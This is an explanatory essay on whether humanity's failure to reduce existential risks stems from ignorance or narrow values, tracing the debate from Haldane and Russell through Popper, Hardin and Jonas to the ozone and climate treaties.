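# Ignorance or narrow values: why humanity fails to reduce existential risks

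## What the two explanations claim and how they can be tested

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. The usual examples are nuclear war, engineered pandemics, extreme climate change and advanced artificial intelligence. Many people who study these dangers think that governments, companies and voters do far too little about them, but disagree about why. Some think the cause is ignorance, because people do not realise how large the dangers are or do not know how to remove them. Others think the cause is narrow values, and that people know enough to act but care too little about strangers, future generations or very large numbers of people to make the necessary sacrifices.

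The physicist David Deutsch defends the ignorance explanation without compromise. When Horgan asked him in *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch* whether war could end, Deutsch said yes, because "all evils are due to lack of knowledge" and only the laws of physics limit what people can find out. On climate change, he ranked geoengineering (deliberate intervention in the climate) ahead of cuts in emissions, which makes the problem largely one of know-how. *Moral Enhancement*, a philosophical paper on improving people's motives, supports the narrow-values explanation. It argues that, on many plausible moral theories, bad or inadequate motives lie behind some of the world's most important problems, including climate change and war. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed both "a lack of understanding" and "a deficit of motivation"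 as obstacles.

### What counts as a failure

Anyone who calls the present effort a failure needs to say what is at stake and how much effort would be enough, and neither question has a settled answer.

Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, date the study of existential risk to a 2002 paper in which Bostrom called a risk existential if it could wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. The philosopher Toby Ord's shorter definition, quoted in *Are existential risks just about humanity*, mentions only the destruction of long-term potential. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, thinks it is still unclear what the notion means, and asks, among other things, whether to measure the loss in potential or in expected value. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, object that the dominant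 approach includes ethical assumptions that most people do not hold, such as longtermism (the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority) and transhumanism (the view that humanity should use technology to outgrow its biological limits).

Bostrom's list of existential catastrophes includes permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never develops the technology it could have. A person who sees little wrong with such a future will do nothing to prevent it. Whether that inaction is a moral failing or an ordinary difference of opinion depends on how existential catastrophe is defined. Human extinction counts as one under all of these definitions, so it is a clearer test case.

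The standard for judging effort matters even more. Bostrom observes that judging how serious a risk is requires choosing a standard of evaluation, which could be one agent's preferences or an ethical judgement about what society ought to value. By the standard of informed self-interest, a society fails if it spends less on protection than its members would pay for their own safety if they knew the facts. Shulman and Thornley use a version of this standard in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* and argue that even this modest standard requires governments to spend much more. The other possible standard is equal concern for everyone, including future people. Bostrom estimates that the Earth alone could support at least 10<sup>16</sup> future lives, so lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives.

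Almost every budget is too small by that second measure. A perfectly informed public that cares only about people now alive falls short by definition, and its narrow concern is necessarily one of the causes. If we judge the same public by its own interests, its narrow concern is not a fault, and any shortfall has to come from ignorance, a government that neglects part of its own population, or difficulty acting together. Two people who use different measures can therefore agree on every fact about what the public knows and feels and still name different causes.

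### Kinds of ignorance, kinds of indifference

Factual ignorance means not knowing, or not believing, that a danger exists, how likely it is or how bad it would be. Bostrom uses probability to mean the confidence that an ideally reasonable observer would have on the evidence now available, so it can apply to an event that has never happened. A person can therefore be factually ignorant by being far too calm or far too alarmed given that evidence. Bostrom adds that a reassuring calculation may contain a mistake. If experts put the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, the chance that their analysis has a hidden flaw could easily be larger, and most of the real risk may come from that possibility.

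People are technically ignorant when they recognise a danger but do not know how to remove it. Bostrom thinks everyone is technically ignorant about existential risk, since the problem of minimising it "has no known solution". Publicity and education may correct factual ignorance but not technical ignorance, which takes research to overcome. A society may decline to fund that research because it does not believe in the danger or does not care enough about the victims.

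The values explanation also covers two conditions: narrow concern, which excludes people such as foreigners or the unborn, and weak motivation, which excludes nobody but still produces no action. Bostrom mentions "moral lethargy" and scope insensitivity, the tendency for feelings to barely grow as the number of victims rises. A patriot who would die for her country but disregards everyone outside it has strong, narrow concern, while a man who sincerely agrees that all lives count equally but never donates has wide, weak concern. They need different remedies, since strengthening the patriot's motives without widening them could leave foreigners worse off. *Moral Enhancement* raises the further difficulty that philosophers agree little about which motives are good. Some prize correct moral reasoning, others sympathy, and others a mixture, so whoever blames values should say which value is missing.

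Either explanation can absorb the other if its terms are defined broadly enough. Deutsch told Horgan that he worried most about weapons of mass destruction in the hands of people with evil ideologies. If an evil ideology counts as a lack of knowledge, no case could count against his explanation. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) identifies the same weakness in the argument that human frailty is the real source of existential risk from AI, because a broad enough reading of "frailty" makes the claim trivially true and useless as a guide to action. Some philosophers hold that narrow concern is itself a kind of moral ignorance, but to keep the two explanations distinct, "knowledge" has to mean knowledge of facts and methods.

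### Two cases that fit neither explanation neatly

Informed people who care about the outcome can still fail because of a collective-action problem, in which everyone would gain if everyone acted, but each does better by leaving the work to others. Bostrom considers existential risk reduction such a problem because it is a global public good: no country can be excluded from the benefit, and one country's safety doesn't reduce another's. Even a large nation that pays for protection captures only a small part of the value it creates. Bostrom notes that future people would gladly pay the present generation to be careful but have no way to do so. Even a world government acting for its living citizens would therefore capture only a fraction of the benefit.

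Philosophers disagree about whether that is also a moral failure. *Is Ignorance of Climate Change Culpable?* sets out the positions on climate change. Johnson argues that individuals caught in a tragedy of the commons, where each person's use of a shared resource harms everyone, have no duty to cut their own emissions. Broome holds that they have duties of justice to do so. Cripps holds that their duty is to help form groups that can act. If Cripps is right, people can be blameless for their emissions but still at fault for never having organised.

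The other awkward case is motivated ignorance. Williams (2020), in *Motivated ignorance, rationality, and democratic politics*, distinguishes it from the ignorance of a voter who never reads climate science because reading takes time. People with motivated ignorance avoid knowledge because they expect bad consequences from having it, as when many people at risk of Huntington's disease refuse a free, accurate and anonymous test. The motive may be private, such as fear of distress or of being driven to an unwelcome decision. It may also be social, since some beliefs signal membership in a group and a person who gives them up may lose friends. Williams argues that such ignorance can be rational for the individual and that it explains an important part of voters' ignorance about climate change.

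On this account, people lack knowledge because they are motivated to avoid it, so they may also resist being given more information. Williams's shorter essay *Motivated Ignorance* links this to collective action: everyone would gain from an informed electorate, yet individuals often gain from staying ignorant. He concludes that the remedy has to change the personal disadvantages of knowing. *Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making* describes a similar pattern in economic games, where people avoid free information that would oblige them to be generous, and then choose more selfishly. The usual explanation is that they want the selfish option without looking selfish, even to themselves, though the paper tests rival accounts. If the usual explanation is right, these people do have some concern for others, because a person with none would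 have no reason to avoid the information.

### The counterfactual test

The two explanations can be tested directly by changing the beliefs and the values of inactive people separately. One test would correct their beliefs, so that they see the danger and the available remedies as a reasonable observer would, while leaving their values as they are. The other would widen or strengthen their concern without changing their beliefs. Whichever change led them to act would suggest why they had not acted before.

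Nobody can change a whole government's beliefs while holding its values fixed, but experimenters can inform some people and not others, and historians can look for moments when knowledge changed faster than values. The test is complicated even as a thought experiment, because a correct belief about a risk could lead people with the same values to do less about it. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, model how people weigh present against future benefits, and find that the risk of extinction makes them more impatient. Parents can partly offset the risk of their own death through their children, but extinction takes the children as well. If humanity faced a 2 per cent chance of extinction every year, there would be only about a 36 per cent chance that anyone would be alive to enjoy a benefit due in 50 years. In their model, a greater threat therefore reduces the incentive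 to invest in avoiding it. This result is theoretical and not a measurement of real people, but it means that short-sightedness, which looks like a defect of values, may partly reflect a belief about how long the world will last.

### A worked example

Suppose a country of 100 million people faces a risk of a catastrophe that would kill everyone in it. A one-year programme costs 40 billion dollars and cuts that year's chance of the catastrophe by 1 in 10,000, which saves 10,000 lives on average.

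Governments price such a cut using the value of a statistical life, which is based on what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of death. If each citizen would pay 500 dollars to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, then 10,000 citizens would pay 5 million dollars for each death avoided. This figure is cautious, since Shulman and Thornley report that the US Department of Transportation used a range of about 7 million to 16.5 million dollars for 2021. At 5 million dollars a life, the programme is worth 50 billion dollars. Each citizen would pay 400 dollars for something worth 500, so the country should go ahead on self-interest alone.

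Now give the government two faults. It believes that the programme cuts the risk by only 1 in 100,000, and it counts only the tenth of the population that supports it. The value it sees in the programme depends on which faults remain:

| | Counts a tenth of the lives | Counts every life |
|---|---|---|
| Believes the cut is 1 in 100,000 | $0.5 billion | $5 billion |
| Believes the cut is 1 in 10,000 | $5 billion | $50 billion |

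With both faults, the programme looks worth 0.5 billion dollars. Correcting only the belief or only the values raises the figure to 5 billion, still far below the price of 40 billion. The counterfactual test is therefore negative for each fault, although either would be enough to block the programme without the other. A researcher who tried only information would wrongly conclude that knowledge does not matter, and one who tried only moral appeals would wrongly conclude that concern does not matter.

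The outcome also depends on the programme's price, which technical ignorance can keep high. If engineers found a way to run it for 4 billion dollars, correcting either the government's misinformation or its partiality would be enough to make it act. If it cost 0.4 billion, the government would pay without either correction. Deutsch's optimism is most persuasive here, because a cheap enough remedy doesn't require the public to be wise or generous.

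A collective action problem can also stop countries from reducing a risk, even if every government knows all the facts and values all its citizens. Suppose a catastrophe would kill all 10 billion people in 100 identical countries, and each country can contribute 40 billion dollars to a programme that reduces the risk. Each contribution cuts the risk by 1 in a million. That saves an average of 100 lives in the country that pays, which it values at 0.5 billion dollars. If all 100 pay, the risk falls by 1 in 10,000 and each country gains 50 billion, for a net profit of 10 billion. But whatever the others do, a country that withholds its payment saves 40 billion and gives up only 0.5 billion, so each country does better by not paying and the programme fails.

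Whether the countries' values are at fault depends on the standard, since none has failed by the standard of self-interest but all have by the standard of equal concern for foreigners. Each payment saves 10,000 lives across the world, worth 50 billion dollars at the same price per life, so a government that gave foreigners equal weight would pay even if no other government did. Valuing a foreigner's life at about 80 per cent of a citizen's would be enough. But a treaty under which each country pays only if all pay would solve the problem without changing anyone's values. Shulman and Thornley give a similar case, in which a measure costing 1 trillion dollars would, on their conservative figures, be too expensive for the United States alone but worth buying for a coalition that split the bill.

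Belief, concern and coordination multiply one another in this example, so there is no fixed answer to which is the main cause. In the single country, correcting the belief first adds 4.5 billion dollars to the programme's perceived value, and then correcting the values adds 45 billion. If the values are corrected first, the two amounts swap. Picking the largest factor does not help much either. If the 100 countries share both faults, a treaty raises each country's expected gain a hundredfold, more than either correction could, but that gain is still only 0.5 billion dollars against a cost of 40 billion.

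It is often more useful to ask which cause is easiest to change. Doubling any one factor doubles the product, whatever the size of the original error, so effort achieves most on the factor that is easiest to double. That might be a small error that a few good studies would fix, rather than a huge one that no one knows how to reduce. But the product must still exceed the price of action, so easy progress on one factor may produce no visible action until the others improve too. Not every easy improvement is safe, however. Bostrom warns that humanity eventually needs more insight, more technology and better coordination, but that gaining certain technologies before the necessary insight and coordination could prove fatal.

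## 1924 to 1979: Russell, Popper and the first statements of both views

The dispute took its modern shape in an exchange between the biochemist J. B. S. Haldane and the philosopher Bertrand Russell. In *Daedalus* (1924), Haldane predicted that science would transform food, birth and death, and considered the objection that humanity armed with science is like a baby with a box of matches. He replied that science improves people's conduct by making bad conduct unbearable. Idealists had called for an end to war for centuries without effect, he argued, but the chemists and engineers who made the First World War so destructive had pushed governments into forming the League of Nations. Haldane thought it might take another world war or two to convince the majority. He pointed out that the most rabid nationalists had stayed behind the front line in the last war, but that nobody would be behind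 it in the next.

This reply assumes that humanity survives the disasters it learns from. Haldane conceded that a war might destroy any chance of organising the whole planet, but he expected another chance within a couple of thousand years, a negligible time to a geologist. He wondered whether a new star seen from India was a world destroyed by its inhabitants' experiments with radioactivity, yet he doubted that induced radioactivity would ever be commercially useful. Nobody can learn from a disaster that kills everyone the first time it happens, so Haldane's mechanism offers no protection against extinction.

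### Russell's case for kindliness

In *Icarus* (1924), the philosopher Bertrand Russell answered that science would probably serve the power of dominant groups rather than human happiness. Science makes people better able to satisfy their desires but doesn't change those desires. Dogs overeat when food is plentiful because they inherited the fierce appetite that wolves need when food is scarce. Russell thought that industrial societies had upset the balance between instinct and circumstance in the same way, but that the danger for people was too much fighting.

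Russell thought selfish individuals did less harm than public-spirited ones, because the strongest collective passions are hatred of other groups and rivalry with them. Frenchmen collectively wanted a populous France that could defeat its enemies, but individually they wanted small families, and he considered the private wish less harmful. His typical offender is therefore the patriot, whose concern is strong but narrow, rather than the egoist who cares about nobody.

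Russell saw the same rivalry in big business. Two oil companies would make more money if they merged, just as two football teams would score far more often if they took turns kicking the ball into the goals. Both the companies and the teams compete instead because they want to win. A binding treaty can solve a collective-action problem, but rivals like these would refuse to sign one because it would end the contest.

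Russell gave knowledge a large role in principle. He wrote that if people did what was most likely to achieve what they deliberately want, intelligence would be enough to make the world "almost a paradise", because what benefits one person in the long run mostly benefits others too. But people who feel an impulse to injure others persuade themselves that doing so is in their interest. As evidence, he described early Quaker shopkeepers, who refused to haggle because they thought it a lie to ask for more than they would accept. Customers found fixed prices so convenient that the Quakers grew rich. Other shopkeepers could have fixed their prices out of self-interest, but none was shrewd enough to see that it would be profitable.

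Russell admitted that he had forgotten where he read this, and the story doesn't establish that the other traders kept haggling out of malice rather than habit. His general claim matters more than the anecdote because it treats bad motives as a cause of ignorance. Williams later gave a similar account of motivated ignorance, with fear or loyalty as the motive instead of hostility. If Russell was right, giving hostile people better information about their own interests will often fail, because the hostility that caused their first mistake will cause another.

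He then considered whether anyone could strengthen kindly impulses directly. If these impulses depend on the glands, he wrote, a secret society of physiologists could kidnap the world's rulers on a single day and inject them with a substance that would make them benevolent. But the physiologists would first have to inject themselves, because otherwise they would prefer to win titles and fortunes by giving army recruits injections that made them ferocious. Russell concluded that even if people knew how to produce kindliness, "we should not do so unless we were already kindly".

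This argument proves less than Russell thought. Kindness varies from person to person, so a few kindly physiologists with the right substance would be enough. People may also have selfish reasons for wanting their neighbours or enemies to be gentler. Russell raises a more plausible obstacle elsewhere in *Icarus*, where he predicts that state officials would control any such treatment and use it to make subjects obedient at home and ferocious abroad. From 2008 onwards, the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu returned to his theme and argued for research into moral bioenhancement, the use of biomedical means to strengthen moral dispositions.

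Russell's only solid hope in 1924 was a world government, which he expected one group, perhaps the United States, to impose by force. He thought it would be cruel at first but grow milder once its rulers felt secure. This remedy doesn't require people to become kinder or better informed first, because it works by removing rival states. Russell was unsure the result would be worth having, and ended by suggesting that the collapse of civilisation might be preferable.

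### The atomic scientists and the Manifesto

After the atomic bombings of August 1945, many of the scientists who had built the bomb began a campaign to educate the public. A group in Chicago founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that December, and the essay collection *One World or None* followed in 1946. Their message was largely factual. They said that other countries would soon have the bomb, that no defence against it would be adequate, and that only international control could make anyone safe. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American project, expected the Soviet Union to need as long as twenty years to build a bomb, while many of the scientists thought it would take about five.

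Albert Einstein chaired the Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists, which raised money for this work. In a telegram of May 1946 he warned that the power of the atom had "changed everything save our modes of thinking", and asked for 200,000 dollars to tell the public that a new type of thinking was essential. "Modes of thinking" could mean beliefs about war or national loyalties. An interview with him in the *New York Times Magazine* the following month is equally ambiguous. He wanted to bring the facts of atomic energy to the public, but the interview's title placed the real problem in the hearts of men.

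The campaign met something like a natural test when the Soviet Union exploded an atomic bomb in August 1949. American leaders who had counted on a long monopoly learned within weeks that they were wrong, and nothing suggests that their values changed in that time. In January 1950 President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to continue, although the government's scientific advisory committee, chaired by Robert Oppenheimer, had advised against a crash programme. The American stockpile grew from about ten bombs in 1946 to more than 31,000 warheads in 1967. The scientists had been right about the facts, but correcting the false belief led the government to build more weapons.

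The negotiations of 1946 suggest that the risk of cheating contributed to the arms race, which Russell could have blamed on hatred. Under the American proposal, the Baruch Plan, the United States would give up its bombs only after an inspection system was working. The Soviet government wanted a ban and the destruction of existing bombs first. Either order left one side exposed if the other cheated. This risk could have prevented agreement even if both governments preferred a world without nuclear weapons, though it is far from certain that Stalin's government did.

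Russell (1946), in *Ideas That Have Helped Mankind*, restated the theme of *Icarus* for the atomic age. He warned that scientific progress without moral and political progress might only increase the size of the disaster. He described people as friendly within the herd and ferocious towards outsiders. As an example of plain indifference, he said that British people enjoyed steaks and hot rolls while German children died of hunger, because the government dared not face public indignation if it asked for sacrifices. If the public knew about the hunger, as Russell implied, ignorance does not explain this case.

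In July 1955 Russell published a manifesto signed by ten scientists, including Einstein, who signed it in the last days of his life. It warned of "universal death", as an essay on Toby Ord's *The Precipice* in the New York Review of Books recalls. The signatories drew on both explanations. They complained that the public, and even many people in authority, had not realised what a war with hydrogen bombs would involve. They also asked readers to think of themselves as members of a species rather than of a nation, and to "remember your humanity, and forget the rest".

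A third argument in the Manifesto depends on neither ignorance nor narrow concern. The signatories reasoned that a peacetime agreement to ban hydrogen bombs would not survive the outbreak of war. Each side would start building them, because if only one side did, that side would win. The signatories still wanted such an agreement because it would reduce tension, but they thought only abolishing war would remove the danger.

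Ord's estimates suggest that people in 1955 who doubted that nuclear war would cause human extinction were not necessarily ignorant of the facts. The New York Review of Books reports that he puts the existential risk from nuclear war over the next century at one in a thousand. He considers nuclear winter, a global cooling caused by smoke from burning cities, unlikely to lead to extinction, and calculates that lethal fallout over the whole Earth would take ten times the present arsenal. The arsenals of the 1960s were larger than today's, so his figures don't settle what a war would have done then. Doubting that hundreds of millions would die is harder to excuse, since Ord estimates that explosions and firestorms alone would kill 250 million.

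Russell never chose between the two explanations, ignorance and narrow values. In *The Duty of a Philosopher in This Age*, written in 1964 and published in 1976, he compared the world to a drowning child, multiplied by many millions, and wrote that people who knew the facts of nuclear war but said nothing were accomplices in mass murder. He also disputed the official claim that large shelters would save most people in a bombed area, arguing that firestorms would roast them underground. He was campaigning against ignorance here, but he also wrote that only "the human passions of pride, envy and hatred" stood between humanity and a far happier life.

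The two halves of his essay are compatible if they concern different people. He thought most people wanted to live and would protest if they understood the danger, but governments had reasons to mislead them, and schools taught a nationalist morality that closed pupils' minds. A few fanatics hated communism so much that they preferred a world without human beings to one containing communists, and more facts about fallout would not change their minds.

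### Popper's reply

The philosopher Karl Popper rejected Russell's diagnosis that people are clever and wicked in "The History of Our Time: An Optimist's View", a lecture he gave at the University of Bristol in October 1956 and later reprinted in *Conjectures and Refutations*. He thought people were good and rather stupid, and was certain that righteous stupidity had killed more people than wickedness. The two men were still on good terms. Grattan-Guinness (1998), in *Karl Popper for and against Bertrand Russell*, records that Russell recommended one of Popper's books to an American publisher and that Popper praised Russell highly on Austrian radio.

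Popper explained the idea again to students in San Francisco in 1962, in an address reprinted in China Heritage's *May Fourth 2025 in Erewhon & the Enemies of the Open Society* (2025). The usual explanation, he said, was that humanity was clever enough to make atom bombs but not moral enough to agree on their control. He proposed the opposite hypothesis, that his generation had been "good, perhaps even a little too good, but also pretty stupid". He called this a working hypothesis and "a bold over-simplification".

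Popper's main example was the failure to stop Hitler. Churchill saw the danger and explained it clearly, but people suspected him of warmongering and accepted the slogan that Germany had suffered unjustly after the First World War, because it appealed to their generosity. His other example was communism, whose founders wanted to free the oppressed but believed that every government is a dictatorship and that the only choice is who dictates to whom. This mistake led Lenin to set up a dictatorship, which had to suppress criticism. Under a rule of terror, the most ruthless people tend to rise. Popper's account of communism therefore starts with a well-meant error but still depends on wickedness, because it needs ruthless people to take advantage of that error.

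Popper and Russell often described the same behaviour. Both blamed nationalism, which Russell called a collective passion and Popper a moral faith resting on a false theory. Popper argued that the supposed natural nations, each with its own territory and borders, hardly exist, because ethnic groups are mixed almost everywhere. If belief in the false theory was the cause, people who learn that such nations hardly exist should give up the principle of national self-determination. Yet Popper observed with dismay that almost everyone, including people whose political interests it harmed, still accepted the principle despite the obvious facts. Russell's theory predicts this persistence. Popper could reply that few people had ever examined the principle critically, but that is true of most beliefs people hold passionately.

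Nuclear arms are a harder case for Popper than appeasement. He mentioned the failure to control them when he stated his opponents' view, but he took his own examples in 1962 from elsewhere. The United States and the Soviet Union did not reject each other's terms for control in 1946 out of too much goodness, and both knew that the bomb could destroy a city. Popper did discuss the bomb in his Bristol lecture, as a case of moral restraint. He recalled that around 1950 even Russell had advocated a preventive war against the Soviet Union. Popper accepted that on purely rational grounds it was worse to let Stalin acquire the power to destroy the world, but said that democracies had become morally unable to start an aggressive war.

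That example fits the formula of too much goodness and too little sense only if the restraint was a mistake. A preventive war would have killed enormous numbers of people, and no nuclear war has happened in the decades since. A few weeks after the lecture, Britain joined France and Israel in attacking Egypt over the Suez Canal. Popper added a note that the episode seemed to support his view, presumably because of the public outcry. But his view was that democracies can't wage an aggressive war, and if a democracy waging one supports that view, it is hard to see what would count against it.

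These objections weaken Popper's diagnosis more than his practical advice. In the 1962 address he said that political theorists should ask how to design institutions so that bad or unwise rulers can't do too much damage, rather than who ought to rule. Such institutions protect people from both wickedness and stupidity, so nobody has to decide which is more common. But they mostly work by letting voters remove a government after it has blundered. Like Haldane's hope, this way of learning from mistakes depends on people surviving them. David Deutsch, who extended Popper's view to all evils, faces the same difficulty.

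### Anders and Hardin fit neither side

The German philosopher Günther Anders thought that people could know about the bomb and mean well, yet still fail to respond. In *The Obsolescence of Man* (1956) he described a "Promethean gap", a widening distance between what people can make and what they can imagine or feel. A crew can bomb hundreds of thousands of people, but nobody can mourn that many. In later essays he called modern people "inverted utopians". Ordinary utopians imagine a world they can't produce, and he thought the makers of the bomb had reversed this by producing a world they couldn't imagine.

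Anders also tried to explain why people who worked on such weapons were calm. He argued that modern production divides a task into so many steps that each worker sees only a small one, and that the final effect is too large for anyone to perceive, just as some stimuli are too faint to notice. He called the result blindness to the apocalypse.

A person in this state can give the correct number of expected deaths, so the problem is not factual ignorance. It resembles Bostrom's scope insensitivity, but Anders was describing a limit of human capacity rather than a lack of goodwill. Neither more statistics nor telling people to care more will overcome it. Anders recommended deliberate exercises to stretch the imagination, and the courage to be afraid, but he gave no evidence that such exercises work. A society could also get round the limit by adopting rules that count lives whether or not anyone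 feels their loss. The Manifesto had already described the same gap when it said that people scarcely realise in imagination that the danger is to themselves and their grandchildren.

The ecologist Garrett Hardin gave an explanation that did not rely on psychological failings at all. His 1968 *Science* article, *The Tragedy of the Commons*, opens with the judgment of two American government science advisers, Jerome Wiesner and Herbert York, that the arms race had no technical solution because both sides were gaining military power and losing security. Hardin defined a technical solution as one that requires a change only in the techniques of the natural sciences and little or no change in human values. He thought population growth had no such solution either.

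His example is a pasture open to all. Suppose ten herdsmen share it, and an extra cow earns its owner 100 dollars a year but does 300 dollars of damage to the grass, and the ten share that loss equally. The owner gains 100 dollars and loses 30, so he is 70 dollars better off. If all ten add a cow, each gains 100 dollars and loses 300, so each ends up 200 dollars worse off. Even a herdsman who fully understands this does better by adding a cow, whatever the others do.

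A herdsman who cared as much about the other nine as about himself would not overgraze the pasture, but Hardin thought that appeals to conscience were self-defeating, because they restrain the conscientious and leave the pasture to everybody else. He also argued that people who limit their families out of conscience leave fewer descendants, so conscience itself dies out over the generations. His remedy was "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon", such as a tax or a quota that binds everyone. Knowledge and values both matter here, since people must see why they need the rule before they will vote for it and must accept a loss of freedom, but neither protects the pasture until the rule exists.

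Hardin was wrong about population, his main application. Russell had noticed in 1924 that French couples wanted fewer children while the state wanted more. Private interest could therefore favour restraint, and average family size worldwide has roughly halved since 1968, in most countries without the coercion Hardin demanded. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom later documented villages that had managed shared pastures and fisheries for generations under their own rules. The villagers could watch one another and punish cheats, which is much harder for rival states with secret weapons programmes. Hardin's argument is therefore stronger for the arms race, his opening example.

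### Jonas and duties to the future

In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), the philosopher Hans Jonas argued that ethics had fallen behind technology. Earlier moral codes dealt with neighbours and contemporaries because human action seldom reached further. Technology now lets one generation damage the conditions of life for all later ones, so Jonas proposed a new duty to act only in ways compatible with the continuation of genuine human life. Haldane had made a related point in *Daedalus*, arguing that a change in the scale of human power can turn good actions into bad ones. His example was patriotism, which better weapons had made a danger to the world.

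Jonas's diagnosis mainly fits the narrow-values explanation, but he did not accuse people of being callous. His model of responsibility was parents' care for a newborn, who can demand nothing and may never repay them. Most people already feel this kind of concern, and the task is to extend it to people who do not yet exist. Since the unborn have no vote and no lobby, he doubted that democracies would make the necessary sacrifices, and he considered whether a well-meaning, well-informed tyranny might do better. Russell had reached a similarly uncomfortable conclusion with his world government, and neither man explained how the public could keep such a ruler well-meaning.

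Jonas also argued that people have a moral duty to try to find out the distant effects of what they do, and to admit how much they can't foresee, because their power to act now exceeds their power to predict. When forecasts conflict and humanity's survival is at stake, he wanted decision-makers to give more weight to the bad forecast than to the good one. He argued that no one has the right to gamble with humanity's existence, even for a large benefit. This rule is clear when only one option is dangerous. But when every option has a frightening forecast, as when giving up nuclear power means burning more coal, a government that fully accepts Jonas's duty still has to work out which danger is greater.

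## 1985 to 2009: why the ozone treaty succeeded and climate policy stalled

In the 1980s governments began to negotiate over two problems that resembled Hardin's commons. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light, and carbon dioxide from fossil fuels was warming the climate. Many countries emitted these gases, which stayed in the air for decades or longer and did harm far from their source. Scientists had warned about both problems well before governments acted. The world almost stopped producing CFCs under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, but greenhouse gas emissions kept rising after the Kyoto Protocol of 1997. Largely the same governments negotiated both treaties, only ten years apart, so comparing them helps to show whether ignorance or narrow values made the difference.

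### How the ozone treaty came about

The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed in 1974 that CFCs would destroy ozone. According to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), American consumers soon cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half, and in 1978 the government banned CFCs in most of them. The harm was skin cancer, which is easy to picture, and giving up spray cans was a small sacrifice.

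European governments had the same science but refused to follow. Britain earned foreign currency from CFC exports, and its government listened closely to Imperial Chemical Industries, one of the largest producers. American producers also resisted further rules. An executive of DuPont, the world's largest producer, told a Senate panel that the theory was "purely speculative".

In 1985 a paper showed that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by about 40 per cent since 1957. The following year DuPont supported international limits. Sunstein thinks that the company had made progress on safe substitutes and expected to sell them abroad. It also wanted as many countries as possible to join, so that production would not move to countries outside the treaty. The Reagan administration remained divided until its Council of Economic Advisers found that the value of preventing deaths from skin cancer far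 exceeded the cost of controls.

The Montreal Protocol committed rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by 1998, and later amendments turned this into a complete phase-out. Poor countries received ten extra years and, later, money to help them switch. Members also agreed to restrict trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out. Governments were willing to sign the treaty in September 1987, before they were certain that CFCs were the main cause of the Antarctic ozone hole. An American scientific panel confirmed this in 1988.

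### Costs and benefits for the United States

Sunstein argues that the United States largely decided the fate of both treaties, and did so based on its own perceived costs and benefits. His figures for Montreal, in 1985 dollars, come from the US Environmental Protection Agency, and those for Kyoto, in 1990 dollars, come from the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer.

| US costs and benefits, in billions of dollars | Benefits | Costs | Net |
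|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal, all members comply | 3,575 | 21 | 3,554 |
| Montreal, the United States acts alone | 1,373 | 21 | 1,352 |
| Kyoto, all members comply | 12 | 325 | −313 |
| Kyoto, the United States acts alone | about 0 | 325 | −325 |

On these figures, the United States would have gained from cutting CFCs even if no other country had joined, whereas Kyoto would have cost it far more than it gained, even with full compliance. The protocol set industrialised countries a target of about 5 per cent below their 1990 emissions but set no limits for China, India or other developing countries. Nordhaus and Boyer calculated that the protocol would reduce warming by only 0.03°C by 2100.

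The Senate's votes fit this account. In 1987 senators voted 80 to 2 to ask President Reagan for aggressive action on ozone. In 1997 they voted 95 to 0 against signing any climate treaty that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy.

Magraw (2008), in *The Worst of Times, or "It Wouldn't Be Cool"*, disputes that such calculations guided policy. He was a government official for most of the 1990s and recalls no commonly accepted analysis of costs and benefits. He blames a Congress hostile to regulation and the Bush administration's ties to the oil industry and dislike of binding international law. He also notes that the Senate never voted on Kyoto itself, because neither President Clinton nor President Bush submitted it. Magraw's recollection is good evidence that officials did not base their decision on a formal cost-benefit analysis. But Sunstein claims only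 that politicians had a rough sense of high costs and low benefits, and the 1997 resolution mentions lost jobs, higher energy prices and the exemption for developing countries.

A more serious difficulty, which Sunstein himself raises, is that a completely unselfish government might have made the same two choices. He roughly estimates that the world would gain more than 900 billion dollars from Montreal and lose between about 120 and 240 billion from Kyoto. The economist Scott Barrett, in *Political Economy of the Kyoto Protocol* (1998), thought Kyoto's total benefits should exceed its costs, provided countries made the cuts where they were cheapest. If Barrett was right, the American refusal put national interest ahead of a global gain. If Nordhaus and Boyer's figures were right, caring equally about everyone then alive would have given the United States no reason to join.

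### Why other countries joined

American self-interest only partly explains the success of the Montreal Protocol. The Environmental Protection Agency projected that the world would lose 50 per cent of its ozone by 2100 with no controls, 49 per cent if only the United States acted, because other countries' emissions would grow, and 1.2 per cent if every country took part. The United States therefore needed the cooperation of countries that had less to gain because skin cancer mainly threatens people with light skin. India and China also objected that countries with less than a quarter of the world's population had produced over 90 per cent of the world's CFCs.

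Money and trade restrictions changed what these countries stood to gain or lose. *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty* (Barrett, 2009) attributes much of Montreal's success to credible sanctions. A credible threat often works without being carried out, and *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) gives an example. The United States put tariffs on imported steel in 2002, and the World Trade Organization ruled against them. The European Union prepared tariffs on politically sensitive American goods, including Florida's citrus fruit, and President Bush withdrew the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were due to start.

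In Barrett's view, a climate treaty must at the same time attract members, make them comply and require deep cuts. Kyoto's negotiators could improve on one of these aims only by giving up another. After the United States withdrew, Canada and Japan would ratify only if they received more generous credit for the carbon their forests absorb. Russia joined with a target equal to its 1990 emissions, although the collapse of Soviet industry had already cut its emissions far below that level. Earlier voluntary pledges had done no better. After a conference in 1988, Austria, Denmark, Italy and Luxembourg each pledged to cut emissions by 20 per cent by 2005, but all four missed that target.

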